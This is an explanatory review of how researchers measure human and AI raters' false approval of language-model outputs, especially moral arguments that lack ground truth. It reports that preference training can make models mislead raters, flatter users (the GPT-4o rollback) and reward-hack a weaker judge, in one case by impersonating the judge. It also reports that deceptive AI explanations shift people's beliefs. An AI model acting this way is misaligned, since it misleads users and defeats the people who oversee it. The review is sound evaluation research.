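# Measuring false approval of AI moral reasoning when no ground truth exists

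## What false approval is and why moral questions make it hard to count

False approval occurs when a rater accepts an output that is wrong or badly reasoned. The rater is a person who judges the answers of an AI system, usually a large language model (a program that generates text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude). Raters sometimes reject good answers too, but false approval deserves separate attention because developers use ratings to train models as well as to grade them, and a blind spot that raters share can shape what the next version of a model writes.

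In mathematics or programming, a researcher can measure how often false approval happens by comparing the raters' decisions with ground truth, also called gold labels. These are answers that count as correct on grounds independent of the rater under test, and a proof checker or a set of software tests can supply them. Nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a woman may break a promise to her ailing father. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) treats moral reasoning as the standard example of reasoning that nobody can check against an objective answer, and points out that people increasingly ask language models for moral advice.

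### How ratings become training

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect preferences, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better and by how much. Asking people to score every answer during training would cost too much, so developers use these preferences to build a reward model that predicts human ratings. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

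The usual reward model gives each answer a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. A one-point lead gives a probability of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The calculation doesn't include whether either answer is true. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is often not correct, because it only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong.

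Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish an output's actual correctness, the rating a person with limited time gives it, and the score from the reward model. Developers want correct outputs, but training optimizes the score. An answer to a reading question can earn a high rating because it picks the right option or because it cites an impressive statistic that the rater has no time to look up. A reward model that imitates such raters will credit the statistic even if it is made up. Raters are also known to take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and favor answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that preference training raised false approval in reading comprehension and programming. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute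 this result largely to faults in the training setup, though they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Whether training moves a model toward convincing errors depends on what the raters reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed this for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. In an idealized version of preference training, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each possible answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it the other half. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the rate of agreement to about 73% if every agreeing answer scores one point higher than the corrections,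 and lowers it to about 27% if the corrections score one point higher.

Preference training can increase or reduce false agreement. When Shapira and colleagues ran public reward models on factual questions in which the user voiced or pressed a mistaken view, agreeing answers had a higher average score than correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several candidate answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on prompts where correction scored higher. The 30 to 40% figure describes how reward models scored answers that a language model wrote under instructions to agree or to correct, so it doesn't measure how often people approve moral errors.

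Something close to the bad case has occurred in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The company followed the users' judgment. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the problem in combination with other changes, but it did not isolate the contribution of each.

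Preference training is now only one part of how developers shape a model. In mathematics and code, they can reward correct answers directly. For tasks without a single right answer, some researchers replace the overall preference with a rubric, a written checklist of what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes this partly because reward models built on preferences tend to fit superficial features of the text. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but false approval can still enter when someone writes it and when a person or model decides whether an answer meets each item. Lambert notes that it is not public how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems, so the present influence of human false approval is uncertain.

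### Counting false approval with an answer key

Four easily confused quantities describe how well raters are doing. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that raters accept. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The share of approvals that are false is the number of accepted wrong outputs divided by the number of all accepted outputs. Discrimination is the approval rate for sound outputs minus the approval rate for unsound ones.

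In an invented example, a model produces 200 outputs before preference training and 200 after it. In each batch, 120 are right and 80 are wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that raters approve (of 120) | 96 (80%) | 102 (85%) |
| Wrong outputs that raters approve (of 80) | 32 (40%) | 52 (65%) |
| All approvals (of 200) | 128 | 154 |
| Approval rate | 64% | 77% |
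| False positive rate | 40% | 65% |
| Share of approvals that are false | 25% | about 34% |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 20 points |

The model is no more accurate than before, but raters give it 26 more approvals, 20 of them for wrong outputs. Their discrimination, which measures how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones, has halved.

Before training, the rater approves 40% of wrong outputs (the false positive rate), and 25% of approved outputs are wrong (the share of false approvals). The share of false approvals depends on how many wrong outputs the model produces, while the false positive rate need not. Discrimination is useful because the false positive rate alone would make a rater who rejects everything look good. Such a rater has a false positive rate of zero but also a discrimination of zero, the same as a rater who approves everything.

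### The same table without the key

Without gold labels, evaluators can't sort the outputs into the 120 and the 80. They can only compare the approval rate, which rose from 64% to 77%.

That rise could also come from a better model. Suppose the raters are as careful as they were at the start, approving 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and training has improved the model so that 185 of its 200 outputs are now right. The raters approve 148 right outputs and 6 wrong ones, for a total of 154 approvals, or 77% again. About 4% of these approvals are false, compared with 34% in the table.

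The algebra is short. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are right, $T$ the approval rate for right outputs and $F$ the false positive rate. The approval rate $A$ is then

$$A = pT + (1-p)F$$

A rating study measures $A$ but not $p$, $T$ or $F$. Collecting ten times as many outputs and ratings gives a more precise estimate of $A$ but does not narrow the possible values of the other three. Even if a researcher knew that exactly 120 outputs were right in each batch, she could not tell whether the false positive rate had gone up. At least 34 of the 154 approvals after training would have gone to wrong outputs, so the rate after training could be anywhere from 42.5% to 100%. That range lies entirely within the range before training, which is 10% to 100%.

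Outside ethics, Wen and colleagues observe, the standard of correctness typically comes from experts who work without a time limit, sometimes several of them together. This is reasonable where careful people who read the same passage or test the same program mostly reach the same answer. But the dilemmas that Tennant and colleagues use set one value against another, so reasonable people can disagree about what to do. More time may improve everyone's arguments without making them agree, and if two careful judges still disagree, choosing one judge's answer as the gold label means taking a side.

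### What "false" can mean for a moral argument

So far "wrong" has covered everything that can go wrong with an output. For moral reasoning that is too coarse. Suppose that a woman asks a language model whether she may move her father, who has dementia, into a care home, although she once promised him that she never would. The model replies that people with dementia live longer in care homes than with relatives, that her father would therefore be happier there, and that moving him is permissible. Suppose also that the claim about life expectancy is untrue. A rater who approves the reply accepts a factual premise, an inference and a verdict with one click. (The verdict is the conclusion of a piece of moral reasoning, here "moving him is permissible", as distinct from the argument for it.)

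A checker can verify the factual premise without settling the moral question. Two doctors who disagree completely about the promise can still look up the same survival figures. Separating the two takes some work, because facts and values are often mixed. Tennant and colleagues note that the facts a person chooses to mention often reflect what that person values, and a statement like "the home neglects its residents" both describes the place and condemns it. A checker would have to extract the descriptive part, such as staffing levels or untreated sores, and verify that.

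A checker can verify part of the inference. Anyone can see that living longer does not imply being happier, whatever they think about promises. They can also spot contradictions and words that change meaning partway through an argument. But much moral reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a reasonable conclusion can stop being reasonable when more considerations are added. In an example from Tennant and colleagues, a person ought to keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee until she learns on the way that her child has had a medical emergency. An argument can leave out such a consideration without containing a bad step. To call the omission an error, a checker has to decide that the missing consideration would have outweighed the others, and in contested cases that requires answering the original moral question.

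Nobody can check the verdict in a contested case without taking a position on the moral question, and some philosophers doubt that contested verdicts can be false. The same is true of moral premises. If the model had argued that a promise to a parent stops binding once the parent forgets it, nobody could use a survey or a rule of logic to determine whether that premise was true.

These failures can occur separately. The reply about the care home contains a false premise and a bad inference, but moving the father may still be the right thing to do. Another reply might have accurate facts and no faulty step, yet reach the wrong verdict because it rests on a mistaken moral premise. A study that reports a single figure for "false approval" of moral reasoning therefore has to specify which failure it counted, since a user who approves a reply can be wrong about the premise and right about the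 verdict. Tennant and colleagues also observe that a model may plausibly defend one verdict when it would just as readily have defended the opposite one, for instance because it was responding to cues about what the user wanted to hear. Inspecting one answer at a time will not catch this problem, because each defense might look fine to a careful reader.

### Substitute measures

A substitute measure is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the false positive rate when no gold label exists. The main proposals form five families:

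- With planted flaws, an experimenter deliberately inserts errors into arguments and counts how often raters accept the arguments anyway.
- Measures based on expert agreement use only cases, or criteria of good reasoning, on which informed judges concur, and treat the shared judgment as the label.
- Consistency measures reword a case without any morally relevant change and record how often the model keeps its verdict, which is its paraphrase consistency.
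- Reversed-verdict tests look for false approval in people's responses to opposite conclusions about the same case, on the assumption that a rater who accepts both has accepted at least one mistake.
- Statistical methods take several raters' judgments of the same outputs and estimate each rater's error rate from the pattern of agreement alone.

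## How false approval is measured where the answers are known

Wen and colleagues had people rate a language model's outputs from before and after preference training, then checked the ratings against an answer key. Critics later found serious problems with the training half of the experiment, but the rating half is still an example of measuring false approval directly, which substitute measures try to approximate when there is no answer key.

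### The two tasks

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each question had four options, and three to five people with no time limit had decided which one was right. Wen and colleagues kept the right option and the wrong option with the most votes. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

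In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

The researchers trained three models, two for reading and one for programming. Both reading models started from a version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, but each was trained against a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading questions. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the researchers lacked enough human judgments to build a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated their raters. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the rule rewarded any program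 that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's correlation with a human rating was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two human raters.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a practice round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, and especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students after removing some for cheating or careless testing. Ordinary users would probably have approved more wrong outputs than these raters did.

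The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Readers had three minutes with the passage and the model's argument. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Raters did not know which model had produced an output, and nobody rated the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as a rejection.

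Readers earned \$3 for a correct decision and \$1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned from \$1 for a fully confident mistake to \$9 for a fully confident correct decision. Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

The reported false positive rate covers only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate can change simply because training changes which questions a model gets wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and raters accept 20% of the 50 with obvious mistakes and 60% of the 50 with subtle ones. The false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects 40 of the answers with obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 53%, although no answer has become more convincing. Comparing the two models on the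 same questions removes most of this problem.

It also shrinks the sample. Of the 250 questions, 200 were balanced between those both models got right and those both got wrong, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. Only one model got the other 50 right. Wen and colleagues reweighted the ratings to estimate the approval and error rates for a typical set of questions.

### What the raters approved

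Correctness hardly changed in any of the three comparisons, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all ratings that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
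| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

A higher false positive rate could just mean that raters became more generous toward every output, right or wrong. The error rates make that unlikely on the reading task. If half of a model's answers are right, the raters' error rate $E$ is the average of the false positive rate $F$ and the share of right answers they reject, $1-T$. Rearranging gives their discrimination:

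$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}F + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-T) \quad\text{so}\quad T - F = 1 - 2E$$

About half of the answers were right in the comparison with the general reward model, so discrimination fell from roughly 18 points to 4. The same calculation for the task-specific reward model gives a fall from about 14 points to minus 17. If that is close to correct, raters had become more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one, which is worse than chance.

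Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions, so the increases of 18 and 24 points each have a margin of error of roughly 13 points in either direction, assuming one rating per output. The increases are therefore hard to attribute to chance, but their true sizes could be much smaller or larger.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the raters had made less effort. Readers used their full three minutes with both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Raters still made more mistakes with the trained model. On the reading task, they also became more likely to approve wrong answers with complete confidence. Programmers mostly shifted to approving wrong programs with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that hard problems can hide bugs.

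The raters' written reasons help explain what had changed. Both the original and the trained reading model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The original model also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments defended one option throughout, and their errors in causal reasoning were harder to spot. In a question about a science fiction story, both models wrongly answered that beings called Belphins were an alien race, when they were robots, and both supported this with selected quotations. A rater objected that the original model's quotation didn't support the claim, but was satisfied by the trained model's quotations.

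On programming tasks, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Raters struggled to follow it and relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The rater caught the error in the original model's program because its structure was clear.

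The researchers also trained models on the answer key, rewarding only correct outputs, and had people rate a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards, which suggests that those rewards caused much of the effect. The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading task because the answer-key reward ignored the quality of the explanations. These were generally unconvincing and left many raters unsure, which counted as rejection. A model that explains its answers badly can therefore have a low false positive rate even if its raters are no better at judging.

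### The failed replication

Chandna and colleagues posted their critique in December 2025 and later published it at ICLR 2026, the machine learning conference where Wen and colleagues' paper had appeared the year before. They had planned to build on Wen and colleagues' experiment, but noticed that their trained reading models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model in the public code chose B for 88.5% of questions.

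Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing information. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories did not. These are a model's estimates, but the true figures are probably not much lower, given how much text was missing.

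The reward models had even less information, because they scored the question, the two options and the model's argument without any of the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether the story supported it. Since the model being trained usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't verify it, the main way left to raise the score was to make the argument more convincing.

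Using roughly the original setup, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the pattern in the training data, with the reward rising while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 to handle the longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and gave the reward model a more detailed prompt. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training.

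A further run kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which doesn't fit well with Chandna and colleagues' claim that the original decline was due entirely to the missing information. The original result looks fragile, because the newer model or the new prompts may have been enough to stop the decline. The experiment did not separate the two.

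The critique covers less of the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The programming reward also partly measured correctness, since it was based on two real tests of each program. But these were the two easiest tests, so a program could earn the full reward while failing every difficult one.

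Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They argue that a model would probably have to learn to exploit its reward model before it could mislead people, and that their corrected training showed no sign of such exploitation. But an increase in accuracy doesn't show how convincing the remaining errors are. Of 200 answers, a model that is 49% accurate gets 102 wrong and a model that is 72% accurate gets 56 wrong. If the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study, raters would approve about 48 wrong answers before training and 39 after it, even though they would be much more likely to approve each wrong answer. Only new human ratings could show whether this happens.

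### The reply

Wen's team replied in the first version of the critique. They described the experiment as a model organism, meaning a model built with a particular flaw so that researchers can study it. They said they had chosen to use defective reward models but had not designed the experiment to mislead human raters. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving them. They regard intention as a matter of degree and still describe the effect as unintended.

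They also argued that the setup was realistic because popular training software often cuts long inputs. The largest AI companies can probably afford to train on full texts, but many smaller ones may not be able to. They withheld the story from the reward model because a person with little time can't check a long article against every argument.

Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice. This is slightly unfair about the reward model, because Wen and colleagues list its inputs in an appendix table, and the story is not among them. But the paper presents the training as a standard setup, and only a reader who studied that table closely would have suspected otherwise.

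Limited time only partly justifies withholding the story from the reward model. A person with three minutes can still look up a quotation or search for a name, and the study's own raters had the passage in front of them. A reward model without the story can't do this, so it imitates a hurried reader poorly. Chandna and colleagues add that human judges in earlier research who worked without the full text had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

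It is still disputed whether ordinary preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. The reading results are weak evidence that it does, and the programming results are somewhat stronger. The measurement of the raters doesn't depend on settling this dispute, and would stand even if the researchers had written every misleading argument by hand. Raters judged two sets of outputs without knowing which set came from the trained model. The answer key showed which outputs were wrong, and raters accepted many more of the wrong ones from the trained model.

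### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with the training faults corrected. The closest later test used an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each answer was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole visible solution, so the main objection to the reading experiment doesn't apply. The trained model's accuracy first rose to a peak of about 73% on problems outside the training set. As training continued, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less closely.

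This makes it harder to argue that training produces convincing errors only when the source of the reward lacks the relevant text. A judge weaker than the model may be enough to produce them. But many of the tricks would probably not work on people. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of the solutions included commentary in which the model impersonated the judge or another participant, which a person would presumably find strange. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to observe the training, and they point out that without it, developers could not tell when the decline had begun or which version of the model to keep.

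*Machine Bullshit (2025)* found that more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating after preference training, which the study describes as a 48% increase. Unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true) also became more common. These results fit the idea that training can make answers both more pleasing and more misleading, but counting misleading phrases doesn't show how many wrong answers a rater accepted.

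Other studies use known answers to examine the judges rather than the effect of training on the model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant that repeatedly gave bad advice still persuaded participants in 61% of the final trials in which they had disagreed with it. This happened even though participants had noticed its poor record, rating how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

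AI judges can be misled by explanations that aren't designed to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 AI judges the same wrong answers with and without explanations. A plain, plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 points, and a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. If human raters respond similarly, false approval could rise as a model gets better at producing ordinary explanations, even if it learns nothing like a strategy of deception.

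### Where the method needs an answer key

Wen and colleagues used gold labels in almost every part of the experiment, including some that came well before the final calculation.

| Step | What the gold label does |
|---|---|
| Preparing the reading questions | Identifies the right option, so that the researchers can pair it with the most tempting wrong one |
| Selecting raters | Shows which applicants make too many mistakes |
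| Imitating raters in programming | Supplies the tests from which the researchers take the two easiest |
| Sampling questions | Lets them balance right and wrong outputs and reweight the results |
| Paying raters | Determines who earns the higher rate |
| Comparing like with like | Finds the questions that both models got wrong |
| Calculating the results | Separates true approvals from false ones and gives the accuracy of each model |
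| Training on a perfect reward | Provides the reward itself |
| Auditing the training | Reveals whether accuracy rises or falls as the reward increases |

The critique also depended on the last step, because Chandna and colleagues could show that better training produced a better model only by counting its correct answers. If the original experiment had used contested moral questions, they could still have found the missing text in the code, but they could not have told from a higher reward after the repair whether the model's moral reasoning had improved.

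A researcher studying moral arguments can use several parts of the design without an answer key. She can hide which model wrote the arguments, limit the raters' time, record their confidence and ask for their reasons. She can also measure a change in the approval rate, such as the increases of 6.0 and 9.4 points on the reading task, but she can't measure what caused it.

Payment for correct answers is hard to replace. A flat fee gives raters little reason to search for a subtle error. Paying them to match the majority encourages them to predict what others will say, and if a misleading argument has persuaded most of the others, a rater who recognizes the error loses money by reporting it.

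## Planted flaws: testing whether raters notice a known error in the argument

A researcher who plants errors in contested moral arguments knows that those arguments are flawed, even if she doesn't know whether their conclusions are right. She can therefore pay raters for finding the errors and count how often they approve a flawed argument.

Planting a flaw works because a conclusion can follow from its premises whether or not it is true. Suppose a rater reads, "Breaking a promise is always wrong. Moving her father would break a promise. So moving him would be wrong." A rater who rejects the first sentence can still see that the conclusion follows. If "always" is changed to "sometimes", the conclusion no longer follows, because breaking this particular promise might not be wrong. People who disagree about whether the daughter should move her father have the same reason to reject the altered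 argument, and anyone who approves its reasoning has made a mistake.

The label also does not depend on a majority. If every rater in a study accepts the altered argument, they are all wrong, and the researcher can show each of them why.

### Building a matched pair

The researcher starts with a clean argument, meaning one whose conclusion follows from its premises and whose factual premises are accurate. The argument doesn't have to be sound in the philosophers' sense, which requires every premise to be true, because nobody can certify a contested moral premise as true.

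A clean argument about the care home might run as follows. A daughter may break a promise to her father if keeping it would put him in serious danger and she has no other way to keep him safe. At home he leaves the gas on and wanders onto a main road. No help she can get would prevent this. So she may move him into a care home. The researcher then changes one thing to introduce a flaw.

| Flaw | Change to the argument | Why it is an error |
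|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | The second premise becomes "At home he is in serious danger of losing his place on the waiting list" | "Danger" has shifted from a threat to his safety to the chance of an inconvenience |
| False dilemma | The third premise becomes "The only alternative is to leave him alone all day" | The description of the case mentions a nurse who could stay with him |
| Dropped premise | The third premise disappears | Nothing now shows that she has no other way to keep him safe |
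| Invented fact | The second premise cites a survey of fatal accidents among people with dementia who live at home | The survey does not exist |

If an argument equivocates or drops a premise, its conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises. With a false dilemma or an invented fact, the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, so the researcher has to rely on the description of the case or on outside facts to show that the argument is flawed. People often leave obvious premises unstated, so a rater who fills in a dropped premise may be charitable rather than careless, unless the case gives a reason to doubt that premise.

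Experts should then check both versions, because the supposedly clean one may also be flawed. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, had a language model extract arguments from *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on three moral theories. About a third of the arguments failed expert review, some because the premises didn't justify the conclusion. Experts can also disagree about flaws. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested people on comments from an existing collection of fallacies, and note that expert annotators had disagreed substantially about it. A researcher can keep only the flaws that all her experts recognize, but this probably removes the subtle ones and makes the raters look better than they are.

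The two versions also need to match in length and style. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, used language models to add emotional wording to fallacious arguments while trying to leave the reasoning unchanged. People's accuracy at telling whether an argument was fallacious fell by 5.5% relative to the originals, and their score for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%. If a researcher's flawed versions were more emotional than her clean ones, she would be measuring the effect of the emotional wording along with the effect of the flaw. Rewriting the versions to match could change the flaw itself, because the models kept the original flaw in only 89% of the rewrites that Chen and colleagues checked. Experts would need to check the arguments again after the last edit.

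Raters should not know which version they have, and no rater should see both, since comparing them would reveal the change. Nahar and colleagues paired each news article with a fallacious comment and a clean one, then showed one comment to half of the participants who saw that article and the other comment to the rest. An especially interesting or irritating article therefore could not favor either version.

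### Why the clean versions are needed

Suppose raters judge arguments written in a plain style and approve 30% of the flawed ones and 80% of the clean ones, a discrimination of 50 points. When the arguments are written in a more fluent style, the raters approve 55% of the flawed ones and 90% of the clean ones, so discrimination falls to 35 points.

If the researcher used only flawed arguments, she would see false approval rise by 25 points but couldn't tell whether fluent writing had hidden the flaws or made raters more likely to approve any argument. She also couldn't tell if a group that approved 30% of flawed arguments would approve only 35% of clean ones.

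Discrimination, too, depends on raters' generosity as well as their skill. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing judgments like these, assumes that each argument gives the rater an impression of its quality and that the rater approves if the impression is good enough. Suppose the impressions of clean and flawed arguments form two bell curves of equal width. If raters lower their standard until they approve 90% of clean arguments instead of 80%, they will also approve about 47% of flawed ones instead of 30%. Discrimination falls from 50 points to 43, although the raters are no worse at telling the arguments apart. On this model, nearly half of the 15-point drop in the example comes from generosity and the rest from missed flaws.

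The experiment also needs to be fairly large. With 100 independent ratings behind each of the four percentages, the margin of error on the 15-point drop is about 17 points, so the true change could be zero. With 400 ratings each, the margin is about 8 points.

### What people notice

Nahar and colleagues used a similar design, though not with moral arguments. Their 505 American participants each rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained one of eight common fallacies, such as a slippery slope or a hasty generalization. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the comments and others that an AI system had. They didn't tell a control group who had written them.

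The control group gave fallacious comments an average rating of 2.40, while participants who believed a person had written them gave 3.35. Clean comments averaged 3.84 and received similar ratings whatever the label, so the gap between clean and fallacious comments shrank from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. Without the clean comments, the study could not have ruled out that people rate human authors more generously in general.

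Participants were also almost as confident about fallacious comments (3.86 out of 5) as about clean ones (3.90), which suggests that a researcher can't find the missed flaws by looking for ratings given with low confidence.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how bad explanations affect people's beliefs. Participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. Some of the feedback was honest, and some was deceptive and labeled a true headline false or a false one true. One group saw only the label, while another also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. For example, one false headline was about an event that Planned Parenthood had supposedly announced, and GPT-3's explanation supported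 it by describing a bus tour for a campaign with a different name.

The published paper reports 11,780 ratings from 589 people. The 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people because it also counts a group that judged trivia statements. The results below are for headlines.

A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings more than honest ones did, though Danry and colleagues had not preregistered that comparison.

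The finding closest to planted flaws concerns logical validity. Danry and colleagues sorted the explanations into valid ones, whose truth would guarantee that the label was correct, and invalid ones, whose truth would not. When a deceptive explanation defended a false headline, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid (a coefficient of −0.35, with p = 0.02), which suggests that some of them noticed the gap. There was no such sign for true headlines. Noticing a bad argument against a true headline should have raised belief in it, but the estimate was negative (−0.31) and not statistically significant.

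This is fairly weak evidence that people can detect invalid reasoning. The researchers sorted explanations GPT-3 had already written instead of making a valid and an invalid version of each, so the valid and invalid explanations concerned different headlines, and some headlines are easier to believe than others. There were only 28 headlines, so if the splits were roughly even, about seven invalid explanations supported false headlines. Participants also rated the headlines rather than the arguments, and someone who spots a bad argument may still believe its conclusion for other reasons. Finally, the researchers could look up whether a news headline was true, which they couldn't do for the answer to a contested moral question.

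### Tests on language models

Researchers have planted fallacies more systematically when testing AI models than when testing people. These experiments provide little evidence about human raters, but AI judges increasingly do the same job, and the experiments show how the planted-flaw method can go wrong.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents LoFa, a collection of 19,492 fallacious arguments for wrong answers to 1,952 factual questions. One language model wrote fake evidence, others turned it into arguments, each using one of ten types of fallacy, and another checked that each argument contained the intended fallacy. The checker agreed with a panel of five experts more than 95% of the time. A model under test first had to answer the question correctly and keep that answer when given the false claim alone. It then saw up to three fallacious arguments and counted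 as resistant if it never switched to the wrong answer.

The largest Llama 3.1 model, an open model from Meta, resisted slippery slope arguments in 88% of cases but equivocation in only 29%. If people's resistance also varies by fallacy, an average over all fallacies could hide a serious weakness. The exact rates probably don't describe current systems, since the models date from 2025 or earlier.

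LoFa lacks the clean controls described above. Its arguments combine a fallacy with fake evidence, and it has no matching set that uses the same evidence in a valid argument. A model that changed its answer may have responded to the fake evidence rather than the fallacy. Testing the false claim on its own didn't separate the two effects, because the claim came without the evidence.

Shen and colleagues avoided contested topics because, they argue, a model that changes its position on something like the length of the school day may just have moved from one reasonable view to another. This is a good objection to measuring changes of position. It has less force if the researcher asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, because that question has an answer even when the topic is contested.

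Legal argument is closer to moral argument. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had language models play US Supreme Court justices. The researchers inserted one of ten types of flaw into an advocate's last statement, such as treating a correlation as a cause or misquoting a justice, and checked whether the model's next question challenged it. The best models caught more than 80% of the flaws for seven of the ten types. All of them struggled with misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples.

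These results also lack a comparison with clean statements. The models asked more hostile questions than real justices do, and they caught more flaws when their instructions told them to pick at minor errors. A model that tends to object has an advantage on this test, and only clean statements would show how often it alleges a flaw that isn't there. The models also weren't good critics in general, even though they caught inserted fallacies. They pushed back less than 10% of the time when an advocate gave up his own case and argued for the other side.

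An experiment by Kierans and colleagues shows how easily the format of an answer can be mistaken for the quality of its reasoning. They asked models to supply the conclusion of a philosophical argument from its premises, or the premises from its conclusion. An AI judge compared the answers with a reference list and calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct claims or adds wrong ones. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, which looks like mediocre reasoning.

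Much of the problem was formatting. Models listed several possible conclusions when the reference had one, or split a two-part claim into two correct halves and got no credit for either. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. When they made Gemini 3.1 Pro give exactly one conclusion, its score on the conclusion questions fell to 0.20. Removing the source passage barely changed some models' scores and raised others', so the models were probably recalling famous arguments from their training. The AI judge agreed only moderately with a human grader, and Kierans and colleagues had no human scores for comparison.

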